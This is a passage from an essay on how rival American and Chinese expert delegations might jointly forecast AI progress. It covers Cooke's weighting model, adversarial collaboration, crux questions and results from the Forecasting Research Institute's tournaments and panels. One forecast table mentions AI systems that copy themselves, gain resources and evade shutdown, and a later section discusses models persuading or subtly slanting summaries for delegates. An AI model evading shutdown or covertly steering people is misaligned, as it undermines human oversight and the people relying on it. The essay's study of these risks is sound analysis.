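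Suppose one expert answers ten questions, and 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers fall in her four bands. The formula gives 0.89, which makes her calibration score 0.83. For a second expert the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six true answers fall outside ranges that should have held nine out of ten. The formula gives 15, and his score is 0.002. The model multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that people can't do well by giving huge ones. Anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff gets no weight. The organisers choose the cutoff that makes the combined forecast score best on the test questions, and here it would almost certainly exclude the second expert.

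Testing weights on the same questions used to choose them proves little. Abigail Colson and Cooke ran a fairer test on 33 commissioned studies in *Cross validation for the Classical Model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They set the weights with 80 percent of the test questions, scored the combined forecast on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. The weighted forecasts beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, compared with 32 when they used the same questions for both. The advantage came from narrower ranges, as the weighted forecasts were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones. Cooke was testing his own method, but a result of 26 out of 33 would be very unlikely if the weights made no difference. These studies did not set rival national delegations against each other, and practitioners still haven't settled on one protocol. In *Recommendations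 on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues compare Cooke's model, IDEA, a modified Delphi and two others for healthcare decisions because no prescriptive guidance existed.

The two delegations would first disagree over the test questions. American and Chinese experts will each do better on data from their own country, so each side should write half the questions and a translator should check all of them. Questions on topics such as recent benchmark results or the price of computing would be closest to the real forecasts. The answers have to stay secret until both sides have replied, so questions about data due to be published have to be asked before publication.

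### Weights that leave out one side

With only ten test questions, luck and familiarity matter a good deal, so most of one delegation could easily fall below the cutoff. If every Chinese expert does, the combined forecast contains only American opinion, and vice versa.

Cooke's model weights experts by how well they judge uncertainty on test questions, and it can exclude all of one government's experts. That may be fine for a single government that wants the best private estimate, but it would produce a poor joint forecast, because the government whose experts were excluded would have no reason to act on the number. The exclusion could also be unjustified. An expert has nothing at stake in the test questions, so she can answer them honestly and then add 20 percentage points to her probability that AI will run a laboratory's research by a given date. If her test score was better than an honest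 colleague's, the model would give her inflated answer more weight than the colleague's. Weighting by accuracy deals with overconfidence and ignorance, but not with strategic misreporting.

But ignoring the test scores would also be a mistake. If one delegation's ranges missed six answers out of ten, readers in both capitals ought to know. A reasonable compromise is to apply the weights only within each delegation, so that both sides remain represented. Suppose the plain averages are 60 percent for the Americans and 10 percent for the Chinese, and the best-scoring members of each say 45 and 20. The organisers can publish both pairs of figures, so readers can see that the gap is 50 points between the full delegations and 25 between their best-scoring members.

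The organisers could also publish each delegation's average test score and let readers weight the forecasts themselves. That would be more honest than hiding the scores in a formula, but some ministries would refuse to send experts to a test if a rival's higher score might become public. The two sides would have to agree before the test whether to publish the scores, since whichever side did worse would object afterwards.

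## Adversarial collaboration and the search for decisive questions

If an American forecast is 60 percent and a Chinese one is 10, a formula that pools them can't explain why they differ. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree try to find out why by jointly designing tests or questions meant to settle their dispute, and they say in advance what the results would mean to them.

### Where the method came from

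The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came to adversarial collaboration through an argument with his wife, Anne Treisman, with whom he was studying visual attention. He kept designing experiments that she agreed beforehand would contradict her theory. The results came out as he predicted, but within minutes she would find an explanation that fitted her view. He did the same when her test of his theory went against him. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman recalled naming this the "15 IQ point benefit", because people explain away an unwelcome result much more cleverly once they have seen it.

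Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) tried a formal version of adversarial collaboration in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* In earlier studies, most people who read about Linda, a bright and politically active woman, had judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging by resemblance. Ralph Hertwig thought some of them read "bank tellers and active feminists" as the two groups added together. Hertwig proposed a wording without this ambiguity, and Kahneman predicted that the error would persist. Barbara Mellers was the arbiter and collected the data.

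Students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted a description. In the first experiment, those asked about bank tellers said 25 on average and those asked about feminist bank tellers, in Hertwig's wording, said 40, an error because the second group is part of the first. Kahneman had predicted this result. Hertwig then suggested removing an unrelated item that every student had also judged, and the error vanished, with averages of 21 and 22. Kahneman in turn added five unrelated items, and the error returned, with averages of 14 and 23. Nobody had expected this pattern. Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that some conditions prevent it, but they still disagreed about the theory.

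The three thought they had invented the method, but in an *Erratum* (2001) they apologised to Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had published a similar collaboration in 1988.

The first step below comes from the description of such protocols in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The other steps come from Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman.

1. Each side describes the other's view fairly enough to satisfy the other side.
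2. If the differences are deep, the two sides choose an arbiter, who referees disputes and controls the data.
3. They design a first test together. Each side names results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and says how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes this down.
4. They accept in advance that the first test will be inconclusive, and each side may propose another.
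5. They publish together, with separate discussions of whatever they still dispute. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other.

The written record in step 3 limits the 15-point benefit, since nobody can later misremember what they predicted. Step 5 prevents participants from suppressing an unwelcome result by withdrawing.

Adversarial collaborations seldom produce a winner. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. Most had found the work harder than an ordinary project, mainly because they spent so long agreeing on methods. About 34 percent said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said nobody's had, and 41 percent gave an answer too complicated to classify. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because nobody who had abandoned a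 collaboration replied.

A more recent project suggests how American and Chinese experts might choose a measure of AI capability. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) disagreed about whether conservatives, or extremists of either kind, hold their beliefs more rigidly than other people. They listed 44 ways in which researchers had measured rigidity and dropped any that one of the adversaries thought flawed. The only measure left was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. A moderator who had taken no side ran all the analyses, and the differences in rigidity were very small in studies of 6,181 Americans.

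A measure that everyone accepts may not be an important one, though. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that looking for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead researchers to test peripheral points. A US–China panel could similarly choose a benchmark that neither side objects to because neither government cares about the result.

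### What makes a question a crux

Forecasters can't run an experiment on 2030, so they look for an earlier event that would be nearly as informative. A crux is a question whose answer would change a participant's view on the main dispute. Call the main question U and the candidate crux C. An expert gives the chance c that C comes out yes, her forecast u₁ of U if it does, and her forecast u₀ if it doesn't. Her present forecast has to be the weighted average of the last two:

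u = c × u₁ + (1 − c) × u₀

C is a crux for her only if u₁ and u₀ differ. How good a crux it is depends on how much they differ and how likely each answer is. The value of information combines these. It starts from a measure of how uncertain a forecast of p is,

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest at 50 percent. The value of information is the amount by which she expects the answer to C to reduce her uncertainty about U:

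H(u) − [c × H(u₁) + (1 − c) × H(u₀)]

A question can be worth at most H(u) to her, which is what she would gain from learning for certain whether U will happen. Results are therefore easiest to read as a share of that maximum.

The value of discrimination measures how much closer two people can expect their forecasts to be once they know the answer to C, whereas the value of information concerns one person. The value of discrimination is positive for a convergent crux, which should shrink their disagreement, and negative for a divergent one, which should widen it. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate it on a logarithmic scale, but the expected gap in percentage points illustrates the idea.

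In an invented example, American and Chinese experts disagree about whether any laboratory will have run its AI research for three months with no human researchers by the end of 2030. The Americans put the probability at 60 percent and the Chinese at 10 percent. The table compares three candidate cruxes, with the American figure first in each pair.

| Candidate crux | Chance of a yes | Forecast of U after a yes | Forecast of U after a no | Value of information, as a share of the maximum | Expected gap afterwards |
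|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the American economy grow by 4 percent a year until 2030? | 25%, 25% | 60%, 10% | 60%, 10% | 0%, 0% | 50 points |
| Will AI systems be good enough to do the researchers' work by the end of 2030? | 75%, 75% | 80%, 13% | 0%, 0% | 44%, 9% | 50 points |
| Will a laboratory run its AI research for a week without people by the end of 2028? | 70%, 10% | 80%, 80% | 13%, 2% | 30%, 55% | 3 to 10 points |

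The question about growth is useless because no answer would change anyone's forecast. The question about ability is informative for both groups but doesn't bring them together. After a yes they would be 67 points apart, and after a no they would agree. Both think a yes has a 75 percent chance, so the expected gap is 0.75 × 67, or 50 points, which is the gap they started with. In general, if two people give C the same chance, they can't expect its answer to narrow the gap between them in percentage points.

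The question about the one-week run is a good crux because the groups disagree about whether it will happen but mostly agree about what it would mean. If it happens, both would put the main question at 80 percent, and if it doesn't, their forecasts would be 11 points apart. The Americans see a 30 percent chance that it won't happen, which makes their expected gap about 3 points (0.3 × 11). The Chinese see a 90 percent chance, which makes theirs about 10 (0.9 × 11). Both groups would learn the answer two years before the main question is settled.

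### The 2023 collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute looked for cruxes like this in a real dispute. The year before, superforecasters and AI experts in its tournament on existential risk had largely failed to persuade each other. The institute recruited 22 people in two camps, divided by their beliefs and not by nationality. The eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe, which covered both extinction and a collapse so deep that humanity would not recover for a million years, above 10 percent.

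Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took ten minutes to forecast and four that took about an hour.

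The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, but three of them cited the growing political response to AI, as GPT-4 had just come out and governments had begun to react. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. An article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

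Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lack of convergence. One was that the camps hadn't engaged with or understood each other. They found moderate evidence against this, since each camp could list the other's main arguments. For example, the concerned group knew that the sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill every human, and the sceptics knew that the concerned group thought nobody had worked out how to make powerful AI safe.

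The camps often expected different things to happen by 2030, but these differences explained little of their dispute. The table gives each group's median answers on some of the candidate cruxes, with the concerned group first. The organisers calculated the last column from participants' other answers.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
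|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1% | 23%, 0.10% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%, 3% | 6%, 0.10% | 32%, 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 1% | 17%, 0.02% |
| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are formally at war for a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 0.20% | 19%, 0.12% |
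| The US and China both belong to a well-funded international body for AI safety | 25%, 15% | 17%, 0.10% | 22%, 0.12% |
| The American economy has grown by 4% a year | 25%, 10% | 25%, 0.10% | 25%, 0.10% |

The best convergent crux was the question about METR. The organisers calculated that its answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics would become ten times as worried if evaluators found the abilities in question, but they gave this only a 1 percent chance. The concerned group would become slightly less worried if evaluators did not find them.

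Some of this follows from arithmetic. A sceptic at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 1 percent, because their forecast today has to equal the average forecast they expect to hold later. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues that two people who knew of a question likely to settle most of their dispute would probably already disagree less. The invented one-week crux is so strong partly because I assumed the groups agreed on what a yes would mean, which real opponents usually disagree about as well.

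The third explanation, different expectations about the long term, fitted much better. The sceptics gave a median 90 percent chance, and the concerned group 88 percent, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The two camps also differed over how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics giving a 30 percent chance of some severe outcome, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the concerned group 40 percent.

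The last explanation was a difference in worldview. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. This difference probably explains why evidence about AI in 2030 would change their views so little, though it is harder to test than the other three explanations.

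The agreement on powerful AI is encouraging for forecasts of capabilities, but it is limited because "by 2100" is a distant deadline and the camps disagreed about nearer events. The concerned group gave a 10 percent chance, and the sceptics 2 percent, on a question about AI writing AI by 2030. For explosive economic growth by 2070, the figures were 43 percent and 2 percent. Two delegations could therefore agree on a forecast for a distant date and still plan for very different decades before it.

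### Objections to the project

Critics of the 2022 tournament complained that its experts weren't good advocates and that participants hadn't engaged for long enough. The organisers responded by choosing people whom staff at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, had recommended or approved, and by paying for many more hours. But Open Philanthropy also funded the project, which weakens this response. A government that picks its own delegation raises a similar problem, though nobody suggests that this project's participants had orders. The organisers also gave the sceptics extra reading and sessions with experts worried about AI risk, which helps explain why the sceptics spent more time than the other side. A US–China version should give both sides the same amount of the other's material to read.

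A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theoretical arguments, so the concerned group may not have particularly preferred them. Another replied that this was probably true, but that long arguments about the future are usually wrong and that the two groups had unequal stakes outside the study. This commenter argued that people who have devoted themselves to AI safety are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1 percent to 2 percent. The need to argue against precedent does explain why the concerned group relied on theory, but it doesn't remove the worry about motives.

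The evidence that the camps understood each other is also weaker than it seems. Step 1 of the method requires each side to be satisfied that the other has understood it, but the organisers never asked participants about this. Instead, they compared the two camps' lists of arguments themselves and found them similar. A third reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that *avoiding* extinction would require many things to go right. Some participants also said the other camp was misunderstanding them.

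The choice of questions is open to criticism too. Ten minutes is very little time to forecast the end of humanity, and with 22 people the organisers could not reliably rank most of the questions. They also didn't ask how forecasts would change if several surprising things happened together. Wording may have spoiled some questions as well. Both camps cared whether AI systems would seek power, but they gave no weight to two questions about it whose conditions were easy to meet. A commenter on LessWrong, where the Forecasting Research Institute also posted its summary, objected that one requirement in the METR question was much harder for a large model to meet than the others. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that better cruxes may exist and invite readers to propose them. That is fair, because the result shows only that these people did not find a strong crux in two months.

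The answers also mix causes with signals. Someone might say that the risk is higher if governments pass strict AI laws, but only because governments would pass them after something frightening had happened. If Chinese experts on a US–China panel gave a higher chance of disaster in a world with an AI treaty, an American official might wrongly conclude that they oppose treaties. Organisers should ask for two estimates, one of how the treaty would change the risk and one of what its existence would suggest about the risk.

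### Experts with governments behind them

The 2023 participants did not represent governments and could revise their views without embarrassing a ministry, yet they barely did. The dispute over extinction is unusually abstract, so this doesn't show that official delegations would also fail to converge, but it is a reason not to expect much from discussion alone.

The search for cruxes would still be useful to rivals, since it can show whether they disagree about facts or about something else. *Why They Disagree*, a study of podcast debates about AI risk, sorts the premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Forecast questions can help with the factual and causal ones, but no benchmark result in 2028 will settle a disagreement between American and Chinese experts about whether it would be good for a state to control AI companies.

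The 2023 project also suggests whom to invite. For each camp, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would become ten times as worried if superforecasters as a group did, but no less worried if the AI safety researchers relaxed. If nationality works in the same way, Chinese experts will listen most to a Chinese colleague who changes her forecast, and Americans to an American. The panel therefore needs members whom experts at home already respect, even if more junior people would find it easier to agree.

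Honest conditional forecasts are harder to get from people with a political stake. Suppose a delegate believes that U has a 20 percent chance if C happens, but says 80 percent to appear open-minded. Under the quadratic rule with a k of $1,000, this lie would normally cost her an expected $360. But the organisers can score the forecast only if C happens, so if she thinks C has a 1 percent chance, her expected loss is $3.60. A delegation could therefore seem ready to be persuaded by events it never expects to see. Organisers should prefer cruxes to which both sides give at least a 10 percent chance, and should be suspicious of any "red flag" that one side thinks almost impossible.

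Experts who publish a crux also show the rival government what evidence to hide or fake. If Chinese experts publish that a certain test result at an American company would convince them that AI research is nearly automated, anyone in Washington who wants Beijing to stay calm has a reason to keep that result secret. Anyone who wants to deter Beijing has a reason to exaggerate it, much as the Soviet air force exaggerated its fleet in 1955 by flying the same ten bombers past observers more than once. The same applies to cruxes that Americans publish about Chinese laboratories. The safest cruxes concern evidence that neither government controls, such as how open models perform on tasks that both sides have seen run.

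Some of the most useful cruxes are about what the governments will do. The concerned group estimated that a war between major powers would roughly double the risk of catastrophe. American and Chinese delegates would know more than most people about the chance of a war or a joint safety body, but they would be forecasting their own leaders' decisions, and a minister might see an honest forecast as disloyal. A group from third countries could forecast these questions instead.

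The arbiter would need more protection than Mellers had. Kahneman and Hertwig risked only their pride, and Kahneman still found the experience quite unpleasant at times. His later paper with Gary Klein, a leading defender of expert intuition, took six or seven years, partly because colleagues on both sides objected to their working together. An engineer who works with a rival state could lose a security clearance. The arbiter's right to publish with one side if the other withdraws is also more serious here, because the report could omit a delegate whose government had promised to support it, or reveal that her government had pulled her out. Both governments should accept that rule in writing before the work starts, and an arbiter from a third country should keep the records.

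### AI systems as assistants

These collaborations take a great deal of work, and AI systems can now do part of it. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published in June 2026, used large language models in a dispute about how people judge the share of minority faces in a display. The models extracted and organised each camp's claims and drafted experimental designs, which the researchers refined into two preregistered experiments. People overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when those faces were also a minority in the viewer's own community. After seeing the results, the two camps had more similar levels of confidence in the main hypotheses. The project had no comparison group working without AI, so it isn't clear how much the models contributed, and good evidence alone may have brought the camps closer.

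The researchers suggest that an AI tool can also act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. That would be much harder between Washington and Beijing, because someone has to choose the model. A Chinese delegate might suspect that an American model had summarised her side's argument in its weakest form, and an American delegate might suspect the same of a Chinese model. The slant could be too subtle for anyone to prove. A model that drafts the list of candidate cruxes also influences which disagreements the panel examines, even if everything it writes is accurate. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company may also be able to read what delegates type into it.

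Another worry is that a model could persuade delegates. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes debates in which people argued with either a human or the model. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in 64.4 percent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. A model given eight weeks of a delegate's forum posts would have much more information about her, and current models are far more capable than GPT-4.

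On the other hand, people may care less about who delivers an argument than these suspicions suggest. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories even when they thought they were talking to a human. The study also notes that an AI might have had an advantage because most models don't come across as belonging to a political side. A rival's national model would lack that advantage. I know of no experiment in which experts from rival states worked with each other's models.

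The delegations could avoid most of these problems by limiting AI systems to a narrow task. Each side could keep its notes private by running an openly downloadable model on its own computers. Both models could summarise the same transcripts, and the arbiter would then check every claim that appeared in only one summary. The models should not argue with delegates or see personal details about them. Each delegation should still approve the final summary of its own view, since step 1 requires the other side to be satisfied and no model can decide that on a delegate's behalf.

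## Whether structured exchange narrows disagreement

Two theorems give a reason to expect honest experts who compare forecasts to end up agreeing. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same probabilities and revise them rationally as evidence comes in, their estimates of an event must be equal if those estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two such people can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their estimates, without sharing their evidence.

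### Aumann's theorem and two delegations

Suppose an American and a Chinese expert both start with a 50 percent chance that AI will run a laboratory's research by the end of 2030. Each has seen the result of one secret test, which comes out positive 80 percent of the time if this will happen and 20 percent of the time if it won't. One expert's test was positive and the other's was negative, so they forecast 80 and 20 percent. Each can infer the other's result from the other's forecast. The two results cancel out, so both experts return to 50 percent.

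The table changes one premise at a time. The countries could be swapped in every row.

| What changes | Where she ends | Where he ends |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| He started from 20 percent instead of 50, and both know it | 50% | 20% |
| His test was positive too, but he says 20 percent and she believes him | 50% | 94% |
| The same, but she thinks he would say 20 percent whatever he had seen | 80% | 94% |

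In the second row they have shared everything they know and are still 30 points apart, so only new evidence can bring them closer. After two more positive tests that both can see, she would be at 94 percent and he at 80. This is a good argument for shared measurement. It suggests that two honest delegations with different starting points should expect test results to narrow their disagreement more than discussion does.

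The third row is more worrying for readers. After she announces 80 percent and he pretends to be persuaded, he can also say 50, and the public will see perfect agreement between two people whose real estimates are 44 points apart.

Common knowledge of each other's estimates is also hard to achieve between delegations. An American expert who suspects that a ministry approved her Chinese counterpart's forecast doesn't know his real estimate, and he may have the same suspicion about her forecast.

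Experts can agree and still be wrong, even when every premise holds. If the event isn't coming, there is a 4 percent chance (0.2 × 0.2) that both tests come out positive, and the two experts would then agree on a 94 percent forecast that is badly wrong. Organisers therefore need to check accuracy separately from convergence, and they can do so only after the outcomes are known.

### Four months of argument in 2022

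The Forecasting Research Institute tested how far argument moves forecasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Accounts differ on the split. A summary by Rose Hadshar, written with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its table shows 88 superforecasters answering a single question. The two figures must be swapped, so there were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The groups differed by profession and track record, and the tournament did not divide participants by nationality.

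Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Participants first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them, which produced more than five million words.

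The institute paid for both persuasion and accuracy. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash. For short-run questions, the institute set money aside to reward accuracy in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. For questions about distant dates, it used reciprocal scoring.

The clearest movement came on the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

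| | First private forecast | End of the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Median AI expert | 6% | 3% |
| Median superforecaster | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

The gap in percentage points halved, but the experts' final probability was still about eight times as high as the other group's. Karger thinks anyone who cares about ratios should see little convergence here. Which measure matters depends on how the forecasts are used. A government that multiplies the probability by the size of the loss will get estimates that differ by a factor of about eight, while one that only wants the risk below 5 percent could accept either final figure.

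The gap narrowed only because the experts lowered their estimate. The superforecasters lowered theirs too, which took them further from where the experts had started. If the groups had been persuading each other, the superforecasters' estimate should have risen. Karger mentions that news about AI safety during those months may have made the experts less worried. Dropouts may also have lowered the experts' median, which could fall without anyone changing their mind if the more worried experts left. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quoted dropout rates of 51 percent for experts and 19 percent for superforecasters.

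### Why so few minds changed

The peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. The rational agents in Aumann's theorem would have converged, but the participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions that would not be resolved for decades. Consistent with this, Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. The same people overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. So even after months on one platform, with payments for predicting each other's answers, participants did not have common knowledge of what the others thought.

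Some participants blamed the format. In the comments on the announcement, one described teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, feedback that often took more than a week, and a first forecast that took 90 minutes. Another had wanted calls, and a third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. These complaints are reasonable, but the 2023 collaboration on AI risk gave its participants video calls and many more hours, and its two camps barely changed their views either. Better conversation probably helps more with misunderstandings than with the kind of disagreement that remained.

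The way organisers ask a question can change forecasts more than months of argument. The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 2 percent. It then showed them a short list of rare events with their probabilities and asked again, and the median fell to one in 30 million. In follow-up work, several people chose the lowest number on the list, so the second answer isn't obviously better than the first. As of 2024 nobody had tried this on experts, who probably have firmer views. A US–China panel should at least use the same scale and examples in both languages, or any gap between the two sides may come from differences in the questionnaires.

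Extinction is also an unusual subject. On AI capabilities, the groups were never far apart by the standards of the field. Experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and superforecasters expected it in 2060. Experts expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. They disagreed much more about consequences. Experts gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2 or 3 percent. Karger said the institute did not have enough data to compare first and final answers on the short-run questions. The tournament therefore provides little evidence on whether discussion narrows disagreement over capabilities, which is what a joint forecast would mostly cover.

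### What the 2025 check found

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The table gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened with AI, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
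| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off. If discussion in 2022 had persuaded every expert to adopt the superforecasters' view, the disagreement would have ended, but the experts' forecasts would have proved less accurate three years later. Their average squared error, with the forecasts scored as yes-or-no questions, would have risen from 0.58 to 0.82.

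On climate technology, the experts would have been more accurate if they had moved toward the superforecasters' forecasts. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but they were closer on AI and further off on climate, so nobody could have known in 2022 which group should move toward the other.

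Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse. But individual forecasters did not beat two crude rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the recent trend. Many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly, which suit such rules.

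Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over a typical individual, a much larger gain than came from being an expert or a superforecaster. The medians still did not beat a simple extension of the past trend. Organisers can get this benefit without anyone changing their mind, but they would lose some of it if discussion made everyone's errors similar. A US–China panel could publish each side's median alongside the trend line as a check on both.

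In the XPT, the correlations between short-run accuracy and views of long-run risk were all close to zero. The results therefore give no evidence that delegations could settle their dispute about 2040 by seeing who does better on next year's benchmarks. The sample is small, with only a handful of questions on AI, and more of the questions will be answered in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

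### A panel that keeps answering

A tournament compares forecasts from the beginning and end of one summer. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the public every month, and is planned to run for three years. It can show whether the gap between groups closes as news arrives, but it isn't a debate between camps, and it mainly compares kinds of expertise, not countries.

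According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the founding report, about half of the total variation in the forecasts is disagreement between experts, and the other half is each expert's own uncertainty. A small example shows what this means for convergence. One expert expects some milestone in 2030 and another in 2040, and each has a standard deviation of five years. The variance of their combined forecast is

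5² + 5² = 50

where the first term is each expert's uncertainty and the second comes from their central dates, which each lie five years from 2035. The combined standard deviation is about seven years. If they talked until both said 2035, it would fall to five. Even complete agreement would leave a government with most of its uncertainty about the date.

LEAP also ran into a wording problem that any joint panel could repeat. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 2030 and asked what share of the panel would choose each description at the end of that year. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, which the institute first reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But an expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, and equally sure that a quarter of any panel will call it rapid, would answer 25 percent. After readers objected, the institute revised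 its report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. If a joint forecast used the same kind of question, officials in both capitals might make the same mistake without noticing.

The panel had completed ten waves of questions by the autumn of 2026. In the eighth, in June, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question for the first time, on AI's effect on society by 2040, which it had first asked in the summer of 2025. Repeating a question is the only clean way to track a gap between forecasts, since new wording can itself change the answers. The ninth wave, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Forecasts of such restrictions may be more useful to rival states than another date for AGI, because each state could compare what foreign experts expect it to do with what it plans to do.

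The tenth wave asked people to forecast health and wealth, assuming rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a forecast of a ten-year increase in life expectancy. Conditional questions like this separate what people think AI will be able to do from what they think will follow.

A related study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), used that separation to find out where disagreement comes from. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the institute and researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Yale, Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with records of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public. This appears to be the survey behind the UN panel's remark that most disagreement remained when people assumed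 the same pace of AI progress.

Two hypothetical pairs of economists show when a joint forecast of AI capabilities can narrow disagreement about economic growth. In the first pair, both expect growth of 2 percent a year if AI progress is slow and 4 percent if it is rapid, but one gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance and the other 60 percent. Their overall forecasts are 2.4 and 3.2 percent, and a joint forecast of AI capabilities could close the gap completely. In the second pair, both give rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expect 2 percent growth without it, but one expects 3 percent growth with it and the other 5 percent. Their overall forecasts are also 2.4 and 3.2 percent, but a joint forecast would not narrow the gap because they already agree about AI progress.

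Most real respondents were like the second pair. If American and Chinese experts are too, they would still disagree about how AI capabilities will affect economies, and perhaps armies, even after agreeing on a joint forecast of those capabilities.

### Newcomers, partisans and rivals

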